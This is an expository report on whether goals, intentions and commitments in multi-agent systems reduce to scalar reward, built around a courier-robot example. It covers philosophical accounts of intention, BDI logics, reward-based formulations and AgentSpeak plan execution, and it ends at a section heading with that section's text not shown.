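# Goals, intentions and commitments in multi-agent systems, and whether they reduce to scalar reward

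## Goals, intentions, commitments and rewards: the basic ideas

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses how to act over time, so it may be a program, a robot or a person. Researchers on multi-agent systems usually describe an agent by its beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments to other agents. Decision theorists and researchers on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error) describe it by a single number, the reward, which it tries to maximize. If reward could replace everything in the longer description, then goals, intentions and commitments would be a convenient shorthand. Whether it can depends on which parts of that description's meaning the replacement is expected to preserve.

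The running example is a courier robot at a crossroads early one afternoon, with a load to collect. It can go to either of two depots, North and South, which are equally far away and equally good in every other respect. It has also promised a customer a parcel by five o'clock, and both depots stock the parcel's contents.

A goal is a condition that an agent is trying to bring about, keep true or avoid. The robot's goal is to have a load on board. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has settled on and that guides its later choices until the agent achieves or drops it. The robot has an intention once it settles on North. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) models are agent designs that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) defines beliefs as the agent's picture of the world, which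 may be partial or wrong, and desires as the states of the world it would like to reach. Intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit. Desires may conflict with one another, but intentions have to be consistent.

### Why intention might be more than belief and desire

The third attitude, intention, comes from philosophy, where its standing is still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson's 1963 account explained an intentional action by a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. On this view, the robot turns north because it wants a load and believes that turning north will get it one. Describing the turn as intentional relates it to that desire and belief, without adding a further state of mind. Davidson later recognised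 that someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe. So in 1978 Davidson identified intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, and likened an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what looks best at present.

The two depots illustrate Michael Bratman's objection to this. The robot cannot judge either depot better than the other. If intending North means judging North better than every alternative, the robot can intend neither and is stuck, like Buridan's ass between two equal bales of hay. If it means judging North no worse than the alternatives, the robot also intends South for the same hour, even though it knows it cannot be at both. People routinely settle ties like this. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) took this ability as one sign that intentions are distinct states of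 mind that do not reduce to clusters of desires and beliefs.

Bratman's fuller, book-length theory (1987) treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives the example of a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The traveller must then work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The intention and the traveller's other plans together rule out some options. The afternoon limousine is no use, because the traveller has arranged to meet an old friend then. The traveller weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus. The traveller also does not reconsider the flight at every piece of news, but would have to if they came to believe it was impossible. Similarly, once the courier has settled on North, it must decide which road to take, rules out a charging slot beside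 South at the same hour, and does not reconsider when it learns that South's queue has become a little shorter. Bratman wants intentions to be stable in this way because deliberation takes time and agents need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

Intentions also differ from goals, at least as this report's courier needs the two words.

Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that both machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Trying for each target is still sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one of them. Intending to hit both would be irrational, because no plan that included both hits could succeed. The player therefore pursues two goals that cannot both be achieved, while intending only to try for each.

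Ordinary speakers seem to say that someone intends to do something, rather than just wants to, once she has settled on doing it. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, asked 206 undergraduates to fill in the missing verb in short sentences about a woman called Beth and some high-risk stock. When Beth had concluded from reasoning about her money troubles that she would buy the stock, 89% chose "plan", "intend" or "decide". When she was still afraid of losing money, 30% did. This is evidence about the concept of intention, and it doesn't show how minds produce the behaviour.

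Sinhababu (2013) argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that desires and beliefs produce all of these features of intention. A desire directs attention to the means of satisfying it, which accounts for the planning problems. An agent that believes it will be at North at three o'clock will not seriously plan to be at South, because it does not plan things it thinks impossible. Resistance to reconsideration needs little explanation, because people do not constantly reopen their beliefs either. The account explains excluded options well, but the tie between the depots is harder. Sinhababu lets small fluctuations in desire tip the balance, as with a drinker who wavers between vodka and tequila on the way to the bar, but a robot that stores two equal and constant numbers has no such fluctuations. It also needs some record of which depot it picked. That record could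 be a belief about where it will be at three, but the belief would then have the role that Bratman gives to intention.

In *The Will*, Carruthers agrees with Bratman about human psychology. He argues that cognitive science uses an irreducible notion of intention, often called "prospective memory", and that an active motor plan suppresses its competitors. Engineers don't need to settle whether human intentions are irreducible, since people can build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires, as Sinhababu grants.

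### Two senses of commitment

Bratman calls an intention a commitment to action, and in this sense commitment means that an agent sticks to its own intention. In work on multi-agent systems, the word more often means a social commitment, which is what one agent (the debtor) owes another (the creditor), usually once some condition holds. In *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argues that the two kinds are related but that theorists must not conflate them, and complains that artificial intelligence had often ignored the social kind. In Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, a practical commitment is one agent's obligation to another to bring about a condition.

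The courier can fail in either sense without failing in the other. If it switches from the North depot to the South depot, it abandons an intention but wrongs nobody, because the customer has no claim on which depot it uses. If it gives up on the parcel at four o'clock, it no longer intends to deliver it but still owes the customer the delivery.

### Reward, return and expected utility

The other description of the courier starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.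 A Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

The agent tries to maximise the expected return. The return adds up the rewards and scales later ones down by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose each depot is two steps from the crossroads, arriving at either gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Driving straight to either depot has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and so does tossing a coin at the crossroads and following the result. A robot that goes one step north, turns round and drives to South arrives on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

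Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a fallen tree blocks the north road, which the robot can discover only after its first step. Setting out for North then has an expected return of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7.29, or about 8.66, so South is the better choice. This is an expected utility calculation. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, which here is the return, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

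This calculation already produces some persistence. One step up a clear north road, going on is worth 10 and turning back for South is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Turning back makes sense only if the reward at South is more than about 12.35. At the crossroads, by contrast, any difference in value between North and South decides the choice.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that this apparatus is general enough for every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) attributes to him the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". That signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number rather than a list.

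In its strongest form, the hypothesis would explain all three attitudes in terms of reward. The courier's goal would be the reward of 10 it receives on arrival. Its intention to load at North would be only a policy that goes north, perhaps with some stored results to save computation. Its promise would be another term in the reward, such as a penalty of 20 if it hasn't delivered by five o'clock.

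The Markov requirement matters once the robot makes a promise. If the robot stands at the same crossroads at the same time on two afternoons, but made the promise on only one of them, a reward that depends only on place and time will be the same on both. The usual repair is state augmentation, which adds memory to the state, in this case an entry that records whether a promise is open. The penalty is then Markov again, but the designer has had to represent the promise explicitly to reward keeping it.

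It also matters whose goals the reward expresses. Bowling and colleagues model goals as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and prove that a Markov reward can express such preferences if and only if they satisfy certain axioms. They consider preferences held by the agent and preferences held by its designer. The courier robot's customer is neither agent nor designer, but has a claim on the delivery whatever either of them prefers.

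### Four standards for a translation

A translation is a construction that turns goals, intentions or commitments into a reward or a policy, or the reverse. Arguments about whether a translation loses anything often go wrong because the people arguing mean different kinds of loss. Four standards distinguish these kinds of loss.

A translation preserves behaviour if the translated agent acts as the original does in a given environment. For example, we can replace the intention of the courier that has settled on North with a reward of 10 for arriving at North and nothing for arriving at South. Under the best policy for this reward, the translated robot drives north, as the original does.

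Preserving ranking requires more, because the translation has to order all policies, good and bad, as the original goal does. The North-only reward fails to do this because it gives 0 for driving to South, the same as for circling the crossroads forever. The robot's goal was a load from either depot, so driving to South should rank as high as driving to North. A reward of 10 at either depot ranks these policies correctly, but it doesn't preserve behaviour, because it leaves a robot that has already settled on North just as free to go south.

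Only the order matters for ranking, and the size of the numbers has no meaning of its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, accordingly treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. Doubling all the courier's rewards doesn't change the order, but adding 2 to the reward for every step reverses it. The direct trip now returns 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, while a robot that never arrives collects 2 per step forever, for a return of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

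The standard of preserving revision requires the translated agent to change course as the original would when beliefs, goals or the environment change. Abel and Ho describe a similar test in which psychologists move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops running to the old place, the psychologists count that as evidence of a goal. If North closes for the day, the original courier drops its intention and drives to South, because it still wants a load, but the robot with the North-only reward has no reason to go anywhere. A translated agent can also revise too readily. If South raises its payment from 10 to 10.1 before the robot leaves the crossroads, the reward that covers both depots makes South worth 9.09 and North 9, so a maximiser switches to South. A robot with an intention of Bratman's kind would normally ignore such a small change.

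Preserving public meaning requires that other agents can still tell what an agent undertook and whether it kept its word. With a penalty of 20 for a late parcel, and with the clock and the open promise added to its state, the courier may be punctual and replan sensibly when a road closes. But the penalty is inside the robot, where the customer can't see it. A second robot that promised nothing, but whose owner rewards punctuality, would behave identically, so a customer watching both could not tell which one owed a parcel. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* raises this problem for definitions of messages based on the participants' beliefs and intentions, which nobody can uniformly determine when different people have built the agents in different ways. A shared record of the debtor, the creditor, the parcel and the deadline would let the customer check whether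 the promise was kept. Such a record preserves public meaning even if the robot's controller never reads it, but in that case it can only help the customer prove that the robot broke its promise, not get the parcel delivered.

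## Logics of belief, desire and intention

Bratman described in prose how intentions behave. Logicians then tried to turn such descriptions into formulas, so that they could prove what an agent with a given intention will do. According to *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017), two attempts have been the most influential. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief and choice, while *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats it as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal.

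### Belief and goal as sets of possible worlds

Both logics describe an agent's beliefs through the ways the world could be, as far as the agent can tell. Logicians call each complete way a possible world. Suppose the courier at the crossroads doesn't know whether North has a queue. It then has two belief-accessible worlds, one with a queue and one without. It believes whatever is true in both, for instance that it is at the crossroads. It does not believe that there is a queue, nor that there is none. The general rule is:

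BEL(φ) is true if and only if φ is true in every belief-accessible world.

Goals work the same way with a second set of worlds, the goal-accessible ones, in which things go as the agent wants. The robot has the goal of getting a load if it gets one in every goal-accessible world. An agent's beliefs and goals must each be consistent, so each set must contain at least one world. Both logics also assume that agents know what they believe and what they don't believe.

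Under this approach, the agent believes every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved, because a logical truth holds in every possible world. It also believes everything that follows from its other beliefs. The same is true of its goals, so the courier has the goal that it either rains or does not rain. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience, and neither logic solves it.

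### Cohen and Levesque: intention as persistent choice

Cohen and Levesque treat a world as a single sequence of events that includes everything the agent will ever do. Their basic motivational attitude is choice, and their realism condition requires the agent to believe that every world it chooses is possible. The worlds compatible with the courier robot's beliefs include some in which it loads at North and some in which it loads at South. When it settles on North, it chooses only worlds in which it loads there. Choice is therefore stronger than desire, since the robot desires a load from South just as much.

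The definition of intention has three steps, given here in the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. The first is an achievement goal, a goal to bring about something that the agent believes is not yet true:

A-GOAL(φ) = CHOOSE(LATER φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some time. The second step adds a condition on giving up, with ∨ for "or" and □ for "always":

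P-GOAL(φ) = A-GOAL(φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

This is a persistent goal, and the agent drops its choice of φ only after it comes to believe either that φ is true or that φ never will be. If the courier has a persistent goal of loading at North, it ignores South's raise from 10 to 10.1, and would ignore a raise to 1,000, because neither would lead it to believe that it has loaded at North or never will. Cohen and Levesque soften this requirement by letting an agent hold a goal relative to some reason, such as the owner's wanting the load, and drop the goal when it stops believing that the reason holds. When that reason is another agent's intention, the result is a first account of commitments between agents. With Nunes, they also developed joint persistent goals for teams.

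The third step gets from goals to intentions. A tow truck might drag the robot to North, and it would then have reached its goal without having done what it intended. So an intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of having done a in a particular way:

INTEND(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test that a condition holds at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". In words, the agent is set on having done *a* immediately after believing it was about to do *a*.

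The formula for intending a condition, such as someone's death, is longer because it has to handle a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to kill his uncle becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The formula requires that the agent believed some action of his would bring about the death, and that he had not ruled out that the action he actually performed would do so. The nephew did not expect that stretch of driving to kill anyone, so he did not carry out his intention.

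On this account, an intention is a pattern in an agent's beliefs and choices over time, not a third attitude separate from them. Whether the courier robot's present choice of North belongs to such a pattern depends on what would make the robot abandon that choice.

### Singh's objections

In 1992 Singh found three faults in this theory, which Creel and colleagues described and tried to repair. The first concerns a theorem that links persistent goals to outcomes. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, and in their theory an agent can drop a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. So an agent that never believes its goal impossible must eventually believe it achieved, and if the agent is never wrong about such things, the goal really is achieved. This argument doesn't require the agent to act, so under these assumptions a robot with a persistent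 goal that it snow in July would get snow by waiting.

Singh also noticed that if intentions are persistent goals, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to ring the customer's doorbell is a persistent goal of having just rung it, and an agent can have a persistent goal only while it believes the goal has not been achieved. Right after the first ring, the agent believes it has just rung the doorbell, so the second ring cannot be intentional.

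The last fault affects agents with several intentions, because the definition requires an agent to believe, just before it starts, that the whole sequence of actions is about to happen. A courier that intends to collect a load and to recharge would have to know in advance how the steps of the two errands will interleave.

Creel and colleagues repair this by tying each intended action to an expected outcome. The second ring is then intentional because it has a different purpose from the first, such as alerting someone who has only just come within earshot. They also distinguish weak from strong intentions. A weak intention is a persistent goal of bringing something about oneself, with or without a plan, and an agent can have many at once. A strong intention adds the belief that one is now carrying out a plan that will succeed. To stop goals from coming true by themselves, they assume that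 an agent with a persistent goal eventually forms a strong intention, unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible.

The second and third faults go away, but with the drawback that Chisholm's nephew now fulfils his weak intention by accident. The answer to the first is less satisfying because it assumes what a theory of intention might have explained, namely why an agent eventually does what it intends.

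### Rao and Georgeff: worlds that branch

In the first logic, a courier that chooses North may also choose worlds in which the road is clear, although it doesn't control the state of the road. Rao and Georgeff separate what the agent can decide from what it doesn't know. Each of their worlds is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches within a tree are the agent's options, and the agent has several trees when it doesn't know the facts. A courier that doesn't know about the queue has two trees, each with branches for going north, going south and circling the crossroads.

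The operator *optional* means "on at least one path from here", and *inevitable* means "on every path from here". The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so optional ◇φ means that the agent has some way of reaching φ.

The agent now has three sets of accessible worlds, for belief, goal and intention. Every belief-accessible tree must contain a goal-accessible tree, which is the same tree with some branches cut off. Every goal-accessible tree must likewise contain an intention-accessible one. The courier gets its goal trees by cutting off the circling branch and its intention trees by cutting off South as well. Two axioms follow, where → means "if … then":

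GOAL(optional ◇φ) → BEL(optional ◇φ)

INTEND(optional ◇φ) → GOAL(optional ◇φ)

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes it has some way of achieving it, and can intend only what is among its goals. They call the first constraint strong realism. Other axioms make the agent aware of its goals and intentions and of the actions that take place. Under a further axiom, INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), an agent that intends a basic action now attempts it now, though the attempt may fail.

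Rao and Georgeff also require that an agent eventually drop every intention, so that it doesn't procrastinate forever. Taken literally, this contradicts logical omniscience, under which an agent always intends every logical truth. They mention limiting the requirement to formulas about actions, so that an agent can go on intending to keep something true. Their logic also needs a restriction of this kind to avoid the contradiction.

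Different agents can have different rules for how long an intention lasts. The symbol I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will come about whatever happens, and U stands for "until", in a sense that allows the first condition to hold forever.

| Persistence | Formula | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ)) | it believes it has succeeded |
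| Single-minded | I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can |
| Open-minded | I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

If the owner cancels the order for a load, only the open-minded courier may turn back. If North closes for the day, the single-minded courier may give up. So may the open-minded one, because by strong realism it loses the goal as soon as it stops believing the goal is achievable. By the two constraints above, the blind courier believes that whatever it intends is possible, and its rule forbids it to drop the intention. It can satisfy the constraints and the rule only by never coming to believe that North is closed. An agent can also mix the strategies, and Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in one that is open-minded about ends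 but single-minded about the means it has picked.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blind agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, and that it really will succeed if its beliefs are always true. The same holds for a single-minded agent if it keeps believing until then that success is possible, and for an open-minded agent if it keeps the goal until then. But they concede that these theorems are not very useful. The proofs never use the axiom that leads from intention to action, so they would hold even for an agent that did nothing intentionally, which is much the same fault that Singh found in the rival theory. A better theorem shows that a single-minded agent comes to believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps believing, while acting, that success is still possible.

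### The side-effect problem

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt. She does not thereby intend the pain. If the dentist offers a painless method she will take it, and if the filling turns out not to hurt she will not go looking for pain elsewhere. A logic of intention should therefore allow all three of these to be true together, where f is the filling and p the pain:

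INTEND(f), BEL(inevitable □(f → p)), ¬INTEND(p)

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every world a dental patient chooses is one she believes possible. In all of them she gets the filling and it hurts, so she chooses the pain too. But she need not intend the pain, because intention requires a persistent goal, one she would drop only if she believed it had come about or never would. If she later learned of an anaesthetic, she could stop choosing pain without believing either, and the pain would then not have been a persistent goal.

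This defence depends on her changing her mind. Rao and Georgeff object that it fails for an agent that always believes the side effect will follow. If a patient remains convinced that fillings hurt until she has hers, she keeps choosing the pain until she believes she is in it, so she meets every condition for a persistent goal of being in pain. Creel and colleagues keep the same defence in their revised theory, but admit that it gets the right answer "for the wrong reasons".

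The branching logic handles this case better. Each belief-accessible tree must contain a goal-accessible tree, but the agent may also have goal-accessible trees that are not contained in any belief-accessible tree. In one of these, the filling does not hurt. Pain is therefore not a goal, however firmly the patient expects it, because it does not occur in every goal-accessible tree. The same construction works for intentions. The patient can still plan for the pain she expects, for example by taking along a strong painkiller.

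The drawback is that some of the worlds describing her goals are worlds she is certain are not real. The solution also covers only side effects that she *believes* will follow. Intentions are still closed under logical consequence, so she also intends anything the filling logically entails.

In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) attribute the problems with earlier formal treatments of intention to the type of logic used. Except for their own earlier work, these treatments had all used normal modal logics, in which an attitude holds whenever its content is true in every world in some set. They propose representing the agent's cognitive state directly, which they argue gives a much simpler model.

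### Plans that get more detailed

Roos makes a different criticism in *The semantics of behavior*: none of these logics captures how Bratman's planners fill in their plans. For example, someone first intends to go to Rome, then to go in the first week of May, then to go that week by train. In both logics, a course of behaviour is a sequence of basic actions that the agent can execute directly. An agent can narrow down a set of such sequences, but it cannot represent "going to Rome" as one abstract action that several more specific actions would carry out.

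Roos also points out that each realism condition has an odd result. Under Cohen and Levesque's version, an agent that believes it will rain tomorrow whatever it does must also want and intend the rain. Under strong realism, an agent that intends exactly one action now, such as switching off the light, must believe that this action is inevitable. This does follow from Rao and Georgeff's axioms. The agent believes that it has the intention and, because it believes every axiom, that such intentions lead to action. So it believes that it will switch off the light, which Rao and Georgeff define as switching it off on every path. It therefore believes that it has no alternative at that moment, even though the branches were meant to represent its alternatives.

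As a remedy, Roos proposes a relation between actions. One action refines another if every state the first can lead to is one the second can also lead to. "Load at North by the ring road" refines "load at North", which refines "load". An agent that does the first thereby does the other two. Roos gives proof rules for this relation but leaves combining it with beliefs, desires and intentions to future work.

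### Intentions as a database

Rao and Georgeff describe how long an agent keeps an intention, but not how it forms one or modifies it when circumstances change. Herzig and colleagues count this among the field's unsolved problems. They say that few formal theories deal with how agents revise intentions, and that logicians have no agreed account of intention. They recommend closer ties with research on planning and on belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them.

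Yoav Shoham had proposed something similar in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). Shoham starts from a planning program that has to store its decisions. It has one database of beliefs about what is true at which time, and another of intentions, each consisting of an action and a time. The courier's intention database might contain "drive north at 1" and "load at 2". The theory gives rules for keeping the two databases consistent. The agent may intend at most one action for any given time. It must not believe that the preconditions of an intended action will be false, but it does believe that the action's effects will follow. The courier can plan to load at 2 without being sure that North will be open, as long as it does not believe that North will be closed.

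The side-effect problem hardly arises here, because the planner put the filling in the intention database, while the pain is recorded only as a belief.

Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) turned this picture into a full theory of revision in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*. They separate beliefs that hold regardless of the agent's plans from beliefs that depend on its carrying them out. Without this separation, an agent that believed it would be loaded by 3 might conclude that it no longer needed to do anything to make that happen. They also check the preconditions of all intended actions together, since a battery charge may be enough for either of two trips but not for both.

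When the agent learns a new fact, it first revises its beliefs and then gives up intentions only as far as it must to make them fit those beliefs again. When it adopts a new intention, it may have to drop older ones, but its plan-independent beliefs stay the same. Van Zee and colleagues state these requirements as postulates, modelled on the standard ones for belief revision. They prove that a revision method satisfies these postulates if and only if it ranks possible courses of events by plausibility and then selects which intentions to keep.

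If North closes, the courier following this theory deletes "load at 2" and keeps as much of the rest of its afternoon plan as it can. It does not drive to South until the planner supplies that new intention, because the database records planned actions but not the wish for a load that motivated them.

### No probabilities and no strengths of desire

In all these theories, the agent either regards a possibility as open or rules it out. A decision tree also has a probability for each chance event and a payoff for each final outcome, from which the agent can work out the best sequence of actions (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*). Rao and Georgeff compare their worlds with such trees in separate work, but their 1991 logic contains no numbers.

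Neither of the two main logics includes probabilities, and this affects them in opposite ways. Suppose a fallen tree may have closed the only road to North. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a courier can have a persistent goal of loading there even if the road is almost certainly closed, because the goal requires only one possible world in which the trip succeeds. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the courier cannot intend to load there even if the road is almost certainly open, because the intention requires a way of succeeding in every world the courier has not ruled out.

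Neither logic can express how much more the robot wants one load than another. Rao and Georgeff note that an agent with several actions open to it cannot act intentionally until it has chosen one. They suggest treating deliberation as an action, or letting the agent pick arbitrarily among the actions it intends. An arbitrary pick is good enough when the depots are equal but would be a poor choice method if South paid a hundred times as much, and the logic cannot represent that difference.

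## How a belief-desire-intention program runs

Rao and Georgeff's logic doesn't specify where an intention comes from. In a BDI program, it comes from a library of short plans that programmers write in advance, each for a particular kind of situation. The running program picks from them as situations arise. Rao published the best-known language for such programs, AgentSpeak, in 1996, and Jason is a widely used implementation of it in Java. Jason agents can also update their beliefs from what they perceive. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) points out that AgentSpeak itself has no mechanism for this. Most BDI robots exist only in simulation, but *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* describes a physical robot similar to the courier. The robot, Hermes, is programmed in Jason to find its way through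 Carleton University's tunnels.

### The courier's plan library

Each plan has a triggering event, a context condition and a body. The event is what makes the plan worth considering, the context is what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable, and the body is a list of steps. Here is a small library for the courier at the crossroads:

```
P1  +!have_load : loaded                            <- (nothing)
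P2  +!have_load : open(north) & not blocked(north)  <- !reach(north); load
P3  +!have_load : open(south) & not blocked(south)  <- !reach(south); load
P4  +!reach(D)  : at(crossroads)                    <- step(D); step(D)
P5  +!reach(D)  : not at(crossroads)                <- step_back; !reach(D)
P6  -!have_load : true                              <- !have_load
```

An exclamation mark indicates a goal. A plus sign means the agent has just acquired the goal, and a minus sign means it has failed to achieve it. D stands for either depot. So P2 applies when the robot has just acquired the goal of having a load and believes that North is open. The plan's body sends the robot to North to load.

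Besides the library, the program stores a list of beliefs, a queue of events and a set of intentions. Each intention is a stack of unfinished plan bodies, and the program always works on the top body in a stack. The belief list is finite, so the agent, unlike an agent in the logics, doesn't believe every logical truth. "Not" is weaker than in the logics, because "not blocked(north)" means only that the robot has no belief that the road is blocked. So the robot can set out for North without having ruled out a fallen tree, which Rao and Georgeff's logic would not allow.

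### One turn of the cycle

The interpreter, which is the program that executes the plans, repeats the same short routine:

1. It reads the sensors, updates the beliefs and adds an event to the queue for each change.
2. It takes one event from the queue.
3. It retrieves the relevant plans, which are those whose triggering event matches.
4. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context conditions follow from the current beliefs.
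5. It chooses one of these and puts its body on a stack. An event from outside gets a new stack. A subgoal's plan goes on top of the intention that posted the subgoal.
6. It picks one intention and runs its top step. If the step is an action, the robot performs it. If it is a subgoal, the interpreter adds a new event to the queue, and the rest of that stack waits.

Suppose the owner gives the robot the goal of having a load. Both depots are open, but a tree has fallen across the north road, and the robot can see it only after one step. The table leaves out changes of belief that trigger no plan.

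| Cycle | Event | Applicable plans | Step that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +!have_load | P2, P3 | P2 posts !reach(north) |
| 2 | +!reach(north) | P4 | one step north, and the robot sees the tree |
| 3 | none | none | the second step north fails |
| 4 | -!have_load | P6 | P6 posts !have_load |
| 5 | +!have_load | P3 | P3 posts !reach(south) |
| 6 | +!reach(south) | P5 | one step back |
| 7 | none | none | P5 posts !reach(south) |
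| 8 | +!reach(south) | P4 | one step south |
| 9 | none | none | one step south |
| 10 | none | none | load |

In cycle 1 the robot could use either P2 or P3, and Jason picks whichever the programmer wrote first. After the failure in cycle 3, the stack holds the rest of P4 on top of the rest of P2. The interpreter searches down the stack for a goal with a failure plan. It finds none for reaching North, but P6 handles the failure of the larger goal, so the robot looks again for a plan to get a load. It now believes the north road is blocked, so only P3 applies.

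The context condition of P6 also determines how persistent the robot is. If the condition is "true", the robot keeps trying until it has a load, even if both roads are blocked, much like an agent with Rao and Georgeff's blind persistence. If the condition required at least one open depot with a clear road, the robot would give up once it knew of no such depot, which is closer to single-minded persistence.

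Some languages don't need P6. In the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), an agent that chooses P2 keeps P3 as a backup and tries it if P2 fails. CAN discards each plan that fails, so if both fail, the courier has nothing left to try for that goal, even if someone has since cleared the road.

### Goals as names and goals as conditions

The interpreter uses "have_load" only as a name that links an event to some plans. When the last step of P3 reports success, the interpreter marks the goal as done without checking whether a load is on board. Researchers call this a procedural goal, or a goal to do something. A declarative goal, by contrast, is a condition for the agent to bring about.

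The difference shows when the world changes in the middle of a plan. Suppose another robot hands the courier a load one step south of the crossroads. With the library above, the courier still drives on to South and tries to load again, because it checks P1 only when it acquires the goal. CAN lets the programmer write a goal with a success condition ("loaded"), a way of pursuing it ("fetch a load") and a failure condition ("both depots closed"). A courier with that goal stops fetching as soon as it believes it is loaded. If it finishes fetching and still isn't loaded, it tries again.

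A reward for being loaded corresponds naturally to the declarative goal, since both depend on the state of the world. The procedural goal depends on which steps the robot has already run, so a Markov reward for fulfilling it would require the state to include the robot's place in its plan.

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) gives one account that covers the different types of goal. It defines a goal, roughly, as a preferred way for the system to develop that the agent has chosen to put effort into. An adopted goal is either active or suspended, and has conditions for activating, suspending and dropping it. These conditions differ between types of goal.

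| Type | The courier's example | When the robot works on it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | drive one round of the depots | from adoption | when the plan has run |
| Achieve | be loaded | while it isn't loaded | when it is loaded, or cannot be |
| Query | find out whether South is open | while it doesn't know | when it knows |
| Maintain | keep the battery above 20% | when the charge is too low or soon will be | when the robot drops the goal |

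The first type is procedural, and the achieve and maintain types are declarative. A maintenance goal can alternate between suspended and active for as long as the robot is in service. AgentSpeak has no construct for maintenance goals, so a programmer would write a plan triggered by the belief that the battery is low. This plan recharges the robot each time, but the program doesn't store the goal of keeping the battery charged.

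Suspending a goal differs from dropping it and adopting it again later, because a suspended intention keeps its stack. If the courier interrupts its trip to recharge, it can resume at the step it had reached. *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents* (Tavares da Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of hospital robots, programmed in Jason, whose missions cannot be suspended. A mission is created, waiting for a team, running, in failure, cancelled or finished. When a high-priority mission needs robots, a central coordinator cancels a low-priority one, which can later restart only from the beginning. The robots repair familiar failures themselves. For unfamiliar ones, the coordinator gets a new plan from a planner, translates it into Jason and sends it to the robots while they are running. In the healthcare experiments, the success rate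 stayed the same regardless of how often failures occurred.

### Choices that the language leaves open

AgentSpeak and CAN don't specify which event to handle first, which applicable plan to use or which intention to advance, so implementations need a rule for each choice. These rules are usually simple; Jason, for instance, handles events in order of arrival and advances each intention one step in turn.

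Such rules ignore how likely a plan is to work. In the earlier calculation, the risk of a fallen tree made South the better choice, but the courier in the trace goes north because P2 comes before P3 in the file. A programmer can replace Jason's selection rules, and a rule that compared expected returns would choose P3. The plans and the way the robot recovers from failure would not change.

The choice between intentions is harder, because steps from one plan can interfere with another. Suppose the courier is also on its way to the customer with the parcel. If it alternates between the two trips one step at a time, it may drive back and forth across the crossroads. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-level intention selection for BDI agents*, chose the next step with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. Their agents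 achieved more goals than agents with earlier selection methods, and the time they took varied less.

### A BDI program as a Markov decision process

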